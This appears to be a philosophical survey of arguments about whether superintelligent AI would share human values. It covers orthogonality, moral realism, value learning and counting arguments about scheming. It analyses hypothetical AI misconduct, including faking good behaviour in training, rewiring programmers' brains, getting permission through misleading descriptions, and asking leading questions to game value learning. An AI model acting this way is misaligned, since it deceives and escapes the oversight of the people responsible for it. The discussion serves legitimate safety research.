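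This form of internalism is also weaker than it may look because, as Bostrom pointed out, another desire could override the moral motivation. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) therefore uses a stronger internalism, on which knowing the moral truth compels an intelligent agent to act on it. He calls the combined position the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true.

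Each part has respectable support, though. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, who study what morality is, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism, 41 per cent internalism and 45 per cent externalism. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both realism and internalism (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

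### Finding moral truths by thinking

The best argument for premise 2 compares morality with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a prime number, yet people know a great deal about primes. A machine capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and it would know without needing observation that no bachelor is married. If it can reason its way to truths like these, it seems arbitrary to suppose it would fail at moral ones. Evolution shaped people to leave descendants, yet they learned to question some of the urges it gave them.

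A mistake about arithmetic or calculus would spoil a machine's plans, but a mistake about whether killing is wrong needn't. The moral mistake needn't involve a contradiction either, since the belief that only Mickey Mouse shapes matter, for example, seems consistent. If reasoning only removes contradictions, a machine that starts with this belief could reason forever and still hold it. A moral realist has to say that reasoning can also reveal truths that don't follow from what the machine already believes. Some philosophers think it can, and give the example that a pain is no less bad because it happens on a Tuesday. This is hard to test, because everyone who reports such an insight already cared about pain.

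The evidence from human beings is mixed. Armstrong points out that great scientists have varied widely in character. He considers Darwin very humanitarian and Newton vindictive, and his examples of evil include Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with home-made bombs. These hand-picked examples show that clever people can be wicked, but not whether they are wicked less often than others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis because he thinks accepting it would mean no longer regarding education as a way to make people morally better.

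Even if Aaronson is right about education, he may be wrong about machines. Suppose a teacher shows a class how pigs suffer on some farms, and several pupils stop eating pork. The lesson worked because those pupils already disliked suffering. The Mickey Mouse machine has no such dislike, so learning the same facts would only add to its knowledge of pigs.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They say that "intelligence" in the first premise means *general* intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, while in the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill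 at achieving a given goal. An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning between its premises.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis doubtful, because someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was worth doing and give it up. If it means instrumental intelligence, they find the danger doubtful. A chess program has no information about electricity or the people who might cut it off, and it would have to reason about more than chess to become dangerous.

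Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a dangerous machine would need the general's breadth of view, and ask why it would then reconsider everything except its final goal.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such machines expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Apparently they don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon list four thoughts of the first kind and ten of the second, and say the line between them seems arbitrary.

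Their list misidentifies what defenders of orthogonality doubt. One of the supposedly forbidden thoughts is that world domination would involve suppressing others and might make them suffer, and another includes the claim that stabbing a human hurts. A superintelligent machine would know both, because they are predictions. It would also have good reason to think that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, since inconsistent goals would waste its efforts. Defenders of orthogonality can accept that the machine could think about all fourteen. They doubt only that thoughts about promises and suffering would change its goals.

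Häggström gives a similar answer, distinguishing the ability to *consider* a claim from the ability to *conclude* that it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider any claim a person can. But greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. If there are no moral truths, a machine that fails to reach moral conclusions has not missed any truth.

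Häggström also suggests that to a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" just means fewer wins, so the claim that killing everyone has negative utility would be false if the machine won just as often. But a machine that understood English would know that Müller and Cannon didn't mean that. Häggström does better when he restates the claim without reference to the machine's goal. For example, killing everyone might break more of the Ten Commandments, or reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The machine could agree with either statement and still care only about Go.

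Müller and Cannon consider four reasons why a machine might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, never do so despite being able to, reflect on them without revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. They think human behaviour counts against all four, since people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, though he leaves open how often it would. He expects it to act on whatever goal it has but rarely change that goal.

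His reason is that comparing goals requires a standard. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, and it expects a billion if it keeps its goal and ten if it switches, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offer 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine would then switch because it would expect more paperclips that way.

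The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its goal of maximising paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, that was never really its final goal. He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind, which believers in the Tall Order deny. His reply to Müller and Cannon therefore shows that a machine could be generally intelligent and still amoral if moral truths don't compel it, but it gives no independent reason to think that they don't.

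Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they don't conclude that AI is safe. An instrumental AGI might value no moral norms at all.

### Counting good judgement as intelligence

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, think the choice between a narrow and a wide sense of "intelligence" depends partly on values. Like "health", the word both describes and praises. In the narrow sense, intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has, a view they call the "instrumentality thesis". The wide sense also includes the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. They argue that the narrow view encourages developers to build machines that can't question the goals people give them, and that the wider view suggests building machines that can disagree.

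That is a fair point about what developers should aim for, but it doesn't show what goals an intelligent machine would have. As in Goertzel's argument with Muehlhauser, redefining "intelligence" would leave the Mickey Mouse machine just as dangerous.

A machine that can object to its orders needs a standard for objecting. If it judges every order by how many Mickey Mouse shapes will result, it will object when people tell it to stop making them. The ability to object would be an improvement only if the machine's standard were good, so developers would still have to find a way to give it a good standard.

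### Whether moral thinking comes with the rest

A machine might be unable to develop great intelligence without also developing moral sensitivity. Dung discusses a 2020 argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence have a common root. For example, a child who learns to notice that a friend is upset becomes better at both comforting people and predicting their behaviour. Part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. If he is right, removing a machine's moral sensitivity might seriously damage its ability to solve other problems.

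On Railton's view, an amoral superintelligence would be unlikely, which directly challenges the weak-wiring claim. His view is still compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because he doesn't say that such a machine is impossible.

Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence only from final goals, so it allows any connection between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in following them. This is a good reply to anyone who infers moral conduct from skill at moral argument. It is less clearly a reply to Railton, because the phrase he uses, being "appropriately responsive" to moral considerations, may include being motivated by them.

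Dung then considers the objection that people do change their final goals after reflecting on them. One of his two answers is that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This is doubtful, since people on hunger strike put something else above eating. The answer would also make nearly everything people care about, including friendship and justice, a means to staying alive.

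His other answer is that machines may differ from people, and he has some evidence for this. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it, and the same methods can make it excellent at collecting almost any kind of reward that isn't too rare. Systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Evidently, a highly skilled system can easily have a pointless objective, at least in a game.

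Dung admits that the inference from games to superintelligence is uncertain. It may be possible to train a system to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks with only some kinds of reward, so its abilities would indirectly restrict its goals. He also treats a goal as little more than a pattern in behaviour, which makes it easy to identify the goal with the reward. But a machine trained with rewards for one thing might end up with a different goal. Railton's suggestion therefore remains open, but to support it he would need an example of an ability that a machine can't acquire unless it already cares about other people.

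### Knowing what is right and not caring

Externalists answer the realist argument by imagining a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and writes admirable papers, but feels no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. If an amoralist is possible, the Mickey Mouse machine could be one too.

Strong internalists hold that sincere moral judgement always motivates, so they can't describe the professor in this way. Dung points out that they usually accept that someone could behave exactly as she does. They deny only that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. They might say that she uses "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong", or that she hasn't fully mastered the word. They would have to say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, and Dung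 writes that this "is not comforting".

His reply shows a tension between premises 2 and 3. The more a philosopher defines moral judgement in terms of motivation, the less obvious it is that intelligence alone would enable a machine to make such judgements. The amoral professor can already predict and explain everyone's moral verdicts as well as anyone. A realist could insist that she still lacks a piece of knowledge that a superintelligence would have, but if she lacks motivation instead, more intelligence won't necessarily supply it.

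Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgement motivates people only if they are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine needn't be psychologically normal. The rationality condition is more promising for the realist, who can say that a fully rational machine would do what it judged to be right. But rationality in this sense includes being moved by moral reasons. The realist would have to show that a machine needs this kind of rationality to predict and plan well, and the case of Parfit's man, who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, suggests that it doesn't.

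### Petersen's argument from coherence

Some philosophers try to derive morality from consistency. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Immanuel Kant and Christine Korsgaard have defended related views. Allan Gibbard objects that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible and plans accordingly.

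Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, accepts that this is a serious objection and makes a longer argument, which starts from an engineering problem. A programmer who tells a machine to maximise paperclips hasn't specified whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts even though it couldn't hold any paper, or whether a clip counts if nobody can ever use it because the machine is turning all the paper and people into more clips. There are too many such questions to answer in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its goal is.

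Learning a final goal sounds impossible, however, because of what Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen thinks people escape the dilemma by looking for coherence, the best overall fit among their beliefs and aims, without treating any of them as beyond revision. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, one can say that he has changed his final goal or that he has found out what happiness involves, and Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between the two.

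As a rough model, he takes a design that Bostrom favours, in which a machine considers many possible utility functions and weighs each by the probability that it is the right one. The score of an outcome o is

Σ P(U) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the candidate functions U. Suppose one plan leaves people alone and makes 1 million usable paperclips, and another uses people as raw material and makes 2 million that nobody will ever use. If p is the probability that only usable clips count, the peaceful plan scores 1 million and the murderous one scores 2(1 − p) million. The machine leaves people alone if p is above 0.5. If the murderous plan would make a billion clips, though, p has to be above 0.999. Uncertainty about the goal therefore protects people only when the machine has little to gain by harming them, or is nearly sure that it shouldn't. The design also needs a rule for working out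 these probabilities, and Petersen admits that how to specify one is a mystery.

He next argues that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future self. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books an operation for a Tuesday and saves money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will remember the plan and try to escape. Hortense seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. Bostrom thinks such a person could still be an excellent planner, but he also says that intelligent agents have reason to keep their goals stable, and Hortense's goals in effect change every Tuesday and change back afterwards.

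A program can copy itself, merge memories with another program or build a successor, so it is hard to say which later program is its future self. Bostrom suggests that it might be better to identify such agents by a continuing goal, which he calls a "teleological thread". Petersen extends the thread backwards to the machine's designers, who passed their goal on to it. He argues that to find out what its goal is, the machine should work out what they wanted, which was paperclips that people could use. No sharp boundary separates the designers' goals from other people's, so the machine ends up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals. Petersen thinks that this plausibly just *is* ethical reasoning.

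The last steps are the weakest. A machine could treat a copy's goals as its own and a stranger's as someone else's even if some cases were borderline, just as a ripe tomato is red even though there is no sharp line between red and orange. It could also use its designers' wishes as evidence of what they meant by "paperclip" without adopting their other wishes, as a translator can study an author's opinions without sharing them. Gibbard's Caligula could accept everything Petersen says about personal identity and still want everyone, including himself, to suffer.

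Petersen acknowledges that his argument doesn't apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to need no learning, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be highly ethical at about 30 per cent. His summary depends on six claims, and if they were independent and each was 82 per cent likely, the chance that all six were true would be about 30 per cent. Those odds would reduce the danger substantially, but Petersen still recommends treading very carefully.

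### If moral truth did take over

In a short post, *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), Armstrong points out that if the orthogonality thesis is false and every superintelligence inevitably arrives at the true morality, its creators can't prevent this and so have built something they can't control. A commenter replied that people who believe in such convergence would probably welcome the loss of control. Armstrong said he knew quite a few people who expected both convergence and control and hadn't noticed the conflict.

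Another participant, Wei Dai, suggested a less sweeping way for the thesis to fail in practice. The only workable methods of building a superintelligence, such as copying the cleverest human minds into computers and letting them improve themselves, might severely limit the goals it can have. Häggström describes a similar middle ground, using an idea he credits to Armstrong. He pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is right, it always ends at the true morality. There could also be a modest number of end points, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have to find out which were good and start the machine close enough to one of them.

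Even if every line of moral reasoning led to the true morality, human norms might not survive. Häggström uses Bostrom's example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure after subtracting suffering. If that theory is true, a machine compelled by moral truth would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are inefficient at this, so the machine would kill everyone. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the rest of the accessible universe, but people could insist on this only if they could still choose the machine's values.

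A realist can reply that the wrongness of killing everyone is far more certain than hedonistic utilitarianism, and that a theory with this consequence is probably false. Most people would agree, but they would be relying on human moral intuitions, and a machine without those intuitions would have to reach the same verdict some other way. To conclude that an AGI will share human norms, the realist must therefore also assume that the moral truths a machine would discover are close to what people already believe.

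## The view that machines taught by people will take on human values

A machine wouldn't need to discover moral truths for itself if people could teach it their norms. Children learn from adults not to hit each other, long before they can give a philosophical reason. Goertzel expects that an AGI could pick up human values in much the same way.

### Possible minds and the minds people build

Goertzel's case starts from the point of his three-headed chicken example, that something can be possible in principle and still be too unlikely to worry about. In his 2015 review, he grants that minds friendly to humans are probably a small fraction of possible minds. He recalls people at Muehlhauser's institute arguing from this that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not care about humans. He answers that people will choose an AGI's initial design rather than pick a mind at random, and that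 the AGI will then develop through its dealings with the people who use and teach it.

This view is a good objection to any argument that bases a forecast only on the range of possible minds. Most ways of piling up steel beams would produce a heap, yet most bridges stand because engineers choose the arrangement. But engineers can choose one that stands only because they know a lot about loads and wind. A bridge designed by someone who had never heard of wind might well fall down, even though its arrangement was also chosen deliberately.

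Goertzel also objects to Bostrom's claim that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would pursue goals such as survival and acquiring resources. He asks whether that means 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent, and says nobody knows enough to choose. He concludes that being unsure whether AGIs will be indifferent to people is no reason to call indifference highly probable. The objection is fair, but the same ignorance extends to machines that people teach, so it is no reason to call indifference improbable either.

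Goertzel made a similar complaint ten years later in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clark (2025), in the mailing-list post *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, quotes him as accepting that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but calling the leap from there to "everybody dies" a failure of imagination. However, Yudkowsky and Soares claim more than a possibility. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a critical essay, describes their central thesis as the claim that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones, and argues that they have no evidence for it. Their thesis is at least about what training produces, which is what a forecast should address.

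### The value learning thesis

In a 2015 essay on the website of IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, Goertzel proposed what he called the value learning thesis. It predicts that an AI will very likely act on human values once it reaches human-level intelligence, provided that it meets these conditions:

- Its general intelligence grows from below the human level to the human level while people are teaching it.
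- Its teachers are reasonably consistent and thorough, and they teach it some variety of human values through its dealings with people in real situations as well as in the abstract.
- It has little computing power to spare beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask.

The argument depends mostly on the condition about computing power. Goertzel thinks that having human values will be much easier than faking them for a machine with few resources. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that human values are so complex that an arbitrary machine would lack them, but Goertzel replies that complex values are also hard to fake. He points out that a web of lies soon becomes difficult to maintain, and that people immersed in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely. He also suggests that the human brain saves effort by using some of the same machinery to run itself and to simulate other people,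 which works best when they share its values.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. Novelists and confidence tricksters can simulate people whose values they don't share. A liar has to remember which story they told to whom, but a machine that hides only its final goal has one secret to keep. Suppose it takes 100 units of computing to work out what a decent person would do. A sincere machine does this and then acts, while the Mickey Mouse machine uses 2 more units to check whether decency still serves its goal. With 101 units each, only the sincere machine can finish, but with 110 both can. Developers who want their machines to do more than the minimum will usually give them spare computing power.

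A machine could also sincerely have the wrong values, such as a wish for its teachers to look pleased. An argument that faking takes a lot of resources doesn't rule this out, because the machine wouldn't be faking anything.

The thesis requires only that the machine act, and judge other people's actions, in basic accordance with human values. It could do so merely by obeying those values. Goertzel evidently hopes for more, since he describes a machine that would be very unlikely to abandon human values even with a good opportunity and nothing to lose. But "some variety of human values" is a loose standard that a machine would meet even if its teachers consistently approved of revenge.

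Goertzel admits in the abstract of the journal version of *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* that this thesis and a companion thesis about machines that improve themselves are "far from definitively proven". He still considers them more solid than Bostrom's theses and more relevant to the future of AGI. The value learning thesis is more relevant, because it is about machines that people raise. It is harder to see why it is more solid, since Bostrom makes a modest claim about what is possible, while Goertzel makes a forecast and supports it mainly with comparisons to people.

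### The nanny with a dopamine drip

Goertzel developed his thesis from an argument that the AI researcher Richard Loosemore made in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Loosemore attacks a familiar story in which people tell a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness, and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Most people would think a person who proposed this plan was insane. Loosemore asks how a machine could be intelligent enough to overpower humanity and still misread its instructions so badly.

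Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI safety, explained the idea in an online discussion reproduced in the IEET essay. He imagined a machine that, when a programmer asks, puts a red block on a green one, turns off the lights and writes a sonnet. When the programmer suggests changing "a summer's day" to "a spring day", it replies that the line wouldn't scan. These tasks require a good grasp of what people mean. If the machine then took "maximise human happiness" as an order to put people on dopamine drips, it would be ignoring so much context that it should have failed the earlier tests.

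Loosemore preferred to reverse the example, imagining a machine that writes a sonnet when the programmer asks for the block and turns off the lights when asked for a sonnet. The machine reports that these actions have nothing to do with the requests, but that its planning module rated them optimal. Nobody would need to fear this machine, because it would be useless.

Loosemore makes the point more formally in his essay. He argues that an intelligent machine would know it makes mistakes, because it would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. He thinks the dopamine story requires the machine to still treat its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that a machine with this fundamental contradiction would have gone wrong throughout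 its development and could never have become superintelligent. He adds that the argument doesn't depend on the machine sharing human morals.

A commenter on the essay gave what is still the best reply. Suppose the programmers define benevolence as B001, and the machine uses its intelligence to maximise B001. It may well notice that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, but that gives it no reason to change, because B001 is its only goal. Such a machine can be as humble about its reasoning as Loosemore likes. It will check its calculations if someone says that the drips won't raise B001. But if the objection is that the programmers never wanted drips, it can agree and carry on without contradiction, because it understands their intention but doesn't care about it.

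Loosemore answered that he was using "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and the gap between that sense and the code was the subject of his essay. Another commenter pointed out that the code contains only the programmers' definition, so the machine needn't have any opinion about benevolence in the ordinary sense. That seems right for a machine built around a formula.

Loosemore also asks why the machine would do something so strange when it never has before. One answer is that the machine, like Bostrom's machine for calculating pi, behaves well only while that serves its goal. Telling jokes and making tea may be the best way to raise B001 until it can build the drips and overcome resistance.

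His argument is much stronger if "maximise human happiness" is a request to a machine that already follows requests sensibly. Nobody wrote separate formulas for moving blocks or discussing sonnets, so the machine must have some general ability to act on what people mean, and it would be odd if that ability failed for this one sentence. People now use language models this way, typing requests into a system already trained to be helpful. The literal-minded genie is a poor model of such a system. But the system might follow requests because it values what people want, or because doing so has so far served some other goal, and its grasp of language doesn't show which.

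Loosemore expects a different kind of design to avoid the problem. In what he calls "swarm relaxation", many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy a large number of weak constraints, whereas logical machines have explicit goal statements. A swarm relaxation system would have no single formula to get wrong. He counts about seven billion such systems with human-level intelligence, namely people, and no logical machines. This is a fair reason to doubt that an AGI must run on a formula. But some people are cruel, so the design doesn't guarantee good values, which would depend on the constraints.

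### A machine trained on smiling faces

Loosemore recounts a long-running dispute between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in which Yudkowsky imagined a machine that learns its goal from examples. Programmers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and a superintelligent machine then tries to produce whatever the network classifies as a smile. Yudkowsky feared that the network would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, so the machine could work well throughout development and later fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

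Hibbard replied that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet so unintelligent that it couldn't tell a smiley from a human face. But the machine could contain two separate recognisers. The one that predicts the world would easily tell a person from a picture, while the network that supplies the goal only produces a score. If that network gives a person's smile 0.98 and a molecular smiley 0.97, the machine can identify both correctly and still choose to make smileys, because it can make far more of them from the same matter. The atoms in one human body would make roughly 7 × 10^21 smileys of a million atoms each.

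Training the network on more pictures, including smileys labelled "not happiness", might not be enough. Yudkowsky argued that even with a million training examples, the simplest boundary around the smiling faces might not exclude every smiley that a superintelligent machine could engineer. Even if it did, the machine would turn all available matter into smiling human faces. The network would then recognise smiles perfectly, but smiles were never what the programmers wanted. No number of pictures of faces would correct this unless some showed people smiling for the wrong reasons.

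Hibbard's reply would succeed if the machine's goal drew on its best current understanding of human happiness, because the goal would then become more accurate as the machine learned. But somebody has to build that connection, because the machine's intelligence doesn't create it.

Yudkowsky agreed that a machine should check its plans with its programmers, but warned that a machine trying to maximise their satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore objected that a machine meant to check its plans first would have asked about the rewiring. He accused Yudkowsky of quietly assuming that the machine puts efficiency above everything else.

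They seem to have had different rules in mind. A machine that tries to maximise approval could rewire people without asking, but a machine that needs permission for every action could not. Loosemore is right that designers could choose the permission rule, but they would also have to make the machine count leading questions and misleading descriptions as violations. Otherwise it could get permission for the rewiring by describing it as a software update.

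### Making people's intentions the goal

If a machine can understand what people want without caring, its developers might make "whatever people want" its final goal. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) explains why this differs from the usual training. By playing chess against itself, the program AlphaZero learned that a queen is worth more than a knight, but it will sacrifice its queen to win. It learned an instrumental goal, while its final goal of winning stayed the same.

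Petersen discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to realise the values that Bostrom has written down and put in an envelope. The machine doesn't know what he wrote, so it studies him and guesses. Meanwhile, it has little reason to harm anyone, since he probably wouldn't have wanted that. Its beliefs about the goal change as it learns, while the goal itself stays the same. In inverse reinforcement learning, a more practical version, the machine infers what people find rewarding from their behaviour, including what they say about themselves and how they coach the machine.

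This is clearly one way a machine could learn human values, but Petersen warns of what he calls "thinkful wishing". Wishful thinkers believe that the world is as they want it to be, while thinkful wishers decide that they want whatever is easy to get, like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

Suppose a machine estimates an 80 per cent chance that people want to be healthy and a 20 per cent chance that they only want to hear that they are. It can achieve 40 per cent of the goal of making them healthy and all of the goal of telling them so. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. If it asked leading questions until the probabilities were reversed, the score would be 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.88. A machine that scored its plans using the probabilities it would have afterwards would therefore ask leading questions. Petersen reports that Tom Everitt and Marcus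 Hutter found this kind of incentive in one design for value learning. They proposed a fix, but worried about how generally it would work.

### The counting argument and its parody

Teaching could fail in several ways, but so far there is no estimate of how likely they are. Some people try to estimate this by counting. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals for an AGI, and 10 of them are compatible with human norms. If each goal is equally likely, the chance of a compatible one is 1 per cent. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, describes the general pattern as follows: if a collection contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X.

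Carlsmith examines a version about "schemers", machines that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Almost any long-term goal could lead a machine to do this, while behaving well without scheming requires a fairly specific goal. Since more goals are compatible with scheming, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a vaguer version more convincing. On that version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

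Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody about arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999 and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair has about 430 million digits. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network on 992 of these problems. Almost every assignment that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the rest wrong, so by the counting argument, the network should too. But such networks generalise to problems they haven't seen.

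Belrose and Pope show that networks can represent the bad assignments by citing an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. Those networks got almost all the training examples right but less than 53 per cent of new ones, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but avoided them, arriving at one that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right.

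Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every outcome the same probability if there is no reason to favour any. The principle works for dice because people make dice to be fair. Elsewhere the answer depends on how one lists the outcomes, as the post on counting arguments illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, someone draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draws a random straight line across the circle from edge to edge. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the random line is chosen.

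- If one picks the line's two ends at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3.
- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
- If one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Drawing a line "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method, and neither does choosing a goal at random. If 10 of 1,000 equally likely goals are compatible with human norms, the chance of choosing a compatible one is 1 per cent. If the same goals are sorted into four equally likely kinds, such as making things, gaining power, collecting reward and keeping human norms, the chance is 25 per cent. Neither figure is based on how developers train a machine.

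In a memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI alignment researcher TurnTrout worried that people were lobbying in Washington for policies based partly on unsound arguments of this sort.

### What the parody counts

In the discussion under the essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a weakness in the parody. Training produces a particular network, and many networks can follow the same rule. Suppose a program has 100 bits of memory. If a rule for addition takes up 40 bits, the other 60 can have any values, so 2^60 programs follow that rule. A table of memorised answers that takes up 90 bits leaves 10 free, so only 2^10 programs contain it. The rule for addition has 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many programs, so counting programs predicts that networks will learn to add rather than memorise answers. Byrnes credits Evan Hubinger, another researcher, with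 the point about spare bits, and concludes that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument.

He then applies it to goals. The instruction "the goal is helpfulness" names one item on a very long list of possible goals that also includes aardvarks and abacuses. An even shorter instruction would be "the goal is", followed by whatever happened to be in the machine's memory. By this count, simplicity gives no advantage to helpfulness.

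This defends the counting argument against the parody, but it assumes a mind with an empty slot that any goal could fill. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a slot, citing Millidge's argument that full generality is computationally demanding. They also doubt that a machine has a goal beyond its patterns of behaviour. They give the example of a frog that snaps at flies, which could be aiming at flies or at little black dots. Where nearly all the black dots are flies, the frog does equally well either way, so evolution doesn't favour one aim over the other. Likewise, they think training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a machine is likely to meet.

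But if someone moves the frog to a laboratory and drops black pellets in front of it, the difference determines whether it eats. An AGI with far more power than it had in training would be in a similar position. Someone who agrees that its goal is only a pattern in its behaviour can still worry about how it would behave in situations nobody has observed.

Another of their examples is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the one with the lowest score. They expect that if it searched through enough plans, it would tell staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. It wouldn't plan to hack the computer it runs on, because nothing in the examples it learned from would give such a plan an extreme score. This is a plausible reason to think that such a system would be less dangerous than Yudkowsky's. Even so,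 endless cleaning is the same kind of failure as a galaxy full of smileys, because the plan gets an excellent score while the patient stays ill.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AIs is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. This is far too confident, because refuting an argument for scheming isn't a reason to rule it out. They briefly give a few positive reasons, one of which is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing subtle signs that it could escape. But useful systems also respond sharply to small cues, as when adding the word "not" to an instruction should reverse what a machine does.

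### What training can tell apart

Counting becomes more useful if each goal has a weight that reflects how strongly training favours it. Suppose h of N possible goals are compatible with human norms, and training makes each of these w times as likely as each other goal. The chance of a compatible goal is then

hw / (hw + N − h)

With the 1,000 goals from before, 10 of them compatible, the results are as follows:

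| Effect of training | Calculation | Chance of a compatible goal |
|---|---|---|
| It favours no goal | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| It makes each compatible goal 99 times as likely as each other goal | 990 / (990 + 990) | 50% |
| It makes each compatible goal 500 times as likely as each other goal | 5,000 / (5,000 + 990) | about 83% |
| It leaves 50 goals that fit the data equally well, 5 of them compatible | 5 / 50 | 10% |

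In the last case, training rules out 950 goals, but the chance is still only 10 per cent because training can't distinguish the 5 compatible goals from the other 45 that remain. The initial number of goals matters much less than whether training can separate the goals people want from others that look the same.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes a similar point with animals. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. The essay argues that nobody knows how hard it would be to set up a process that produces "don't kill us" as reliably, and it accepts, unlike Belrose and Pope, that counting provides some evidence. One commenter who defends counting arguments gave a random superintelligent network practically no chance of being friendly. He raised this to about 20 per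 cent for a network that starts from pretraining, the broad first stage of training, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. He made up the figures for illustration, but they show that even someone who takes counting seriously can reach even odds after considering training.

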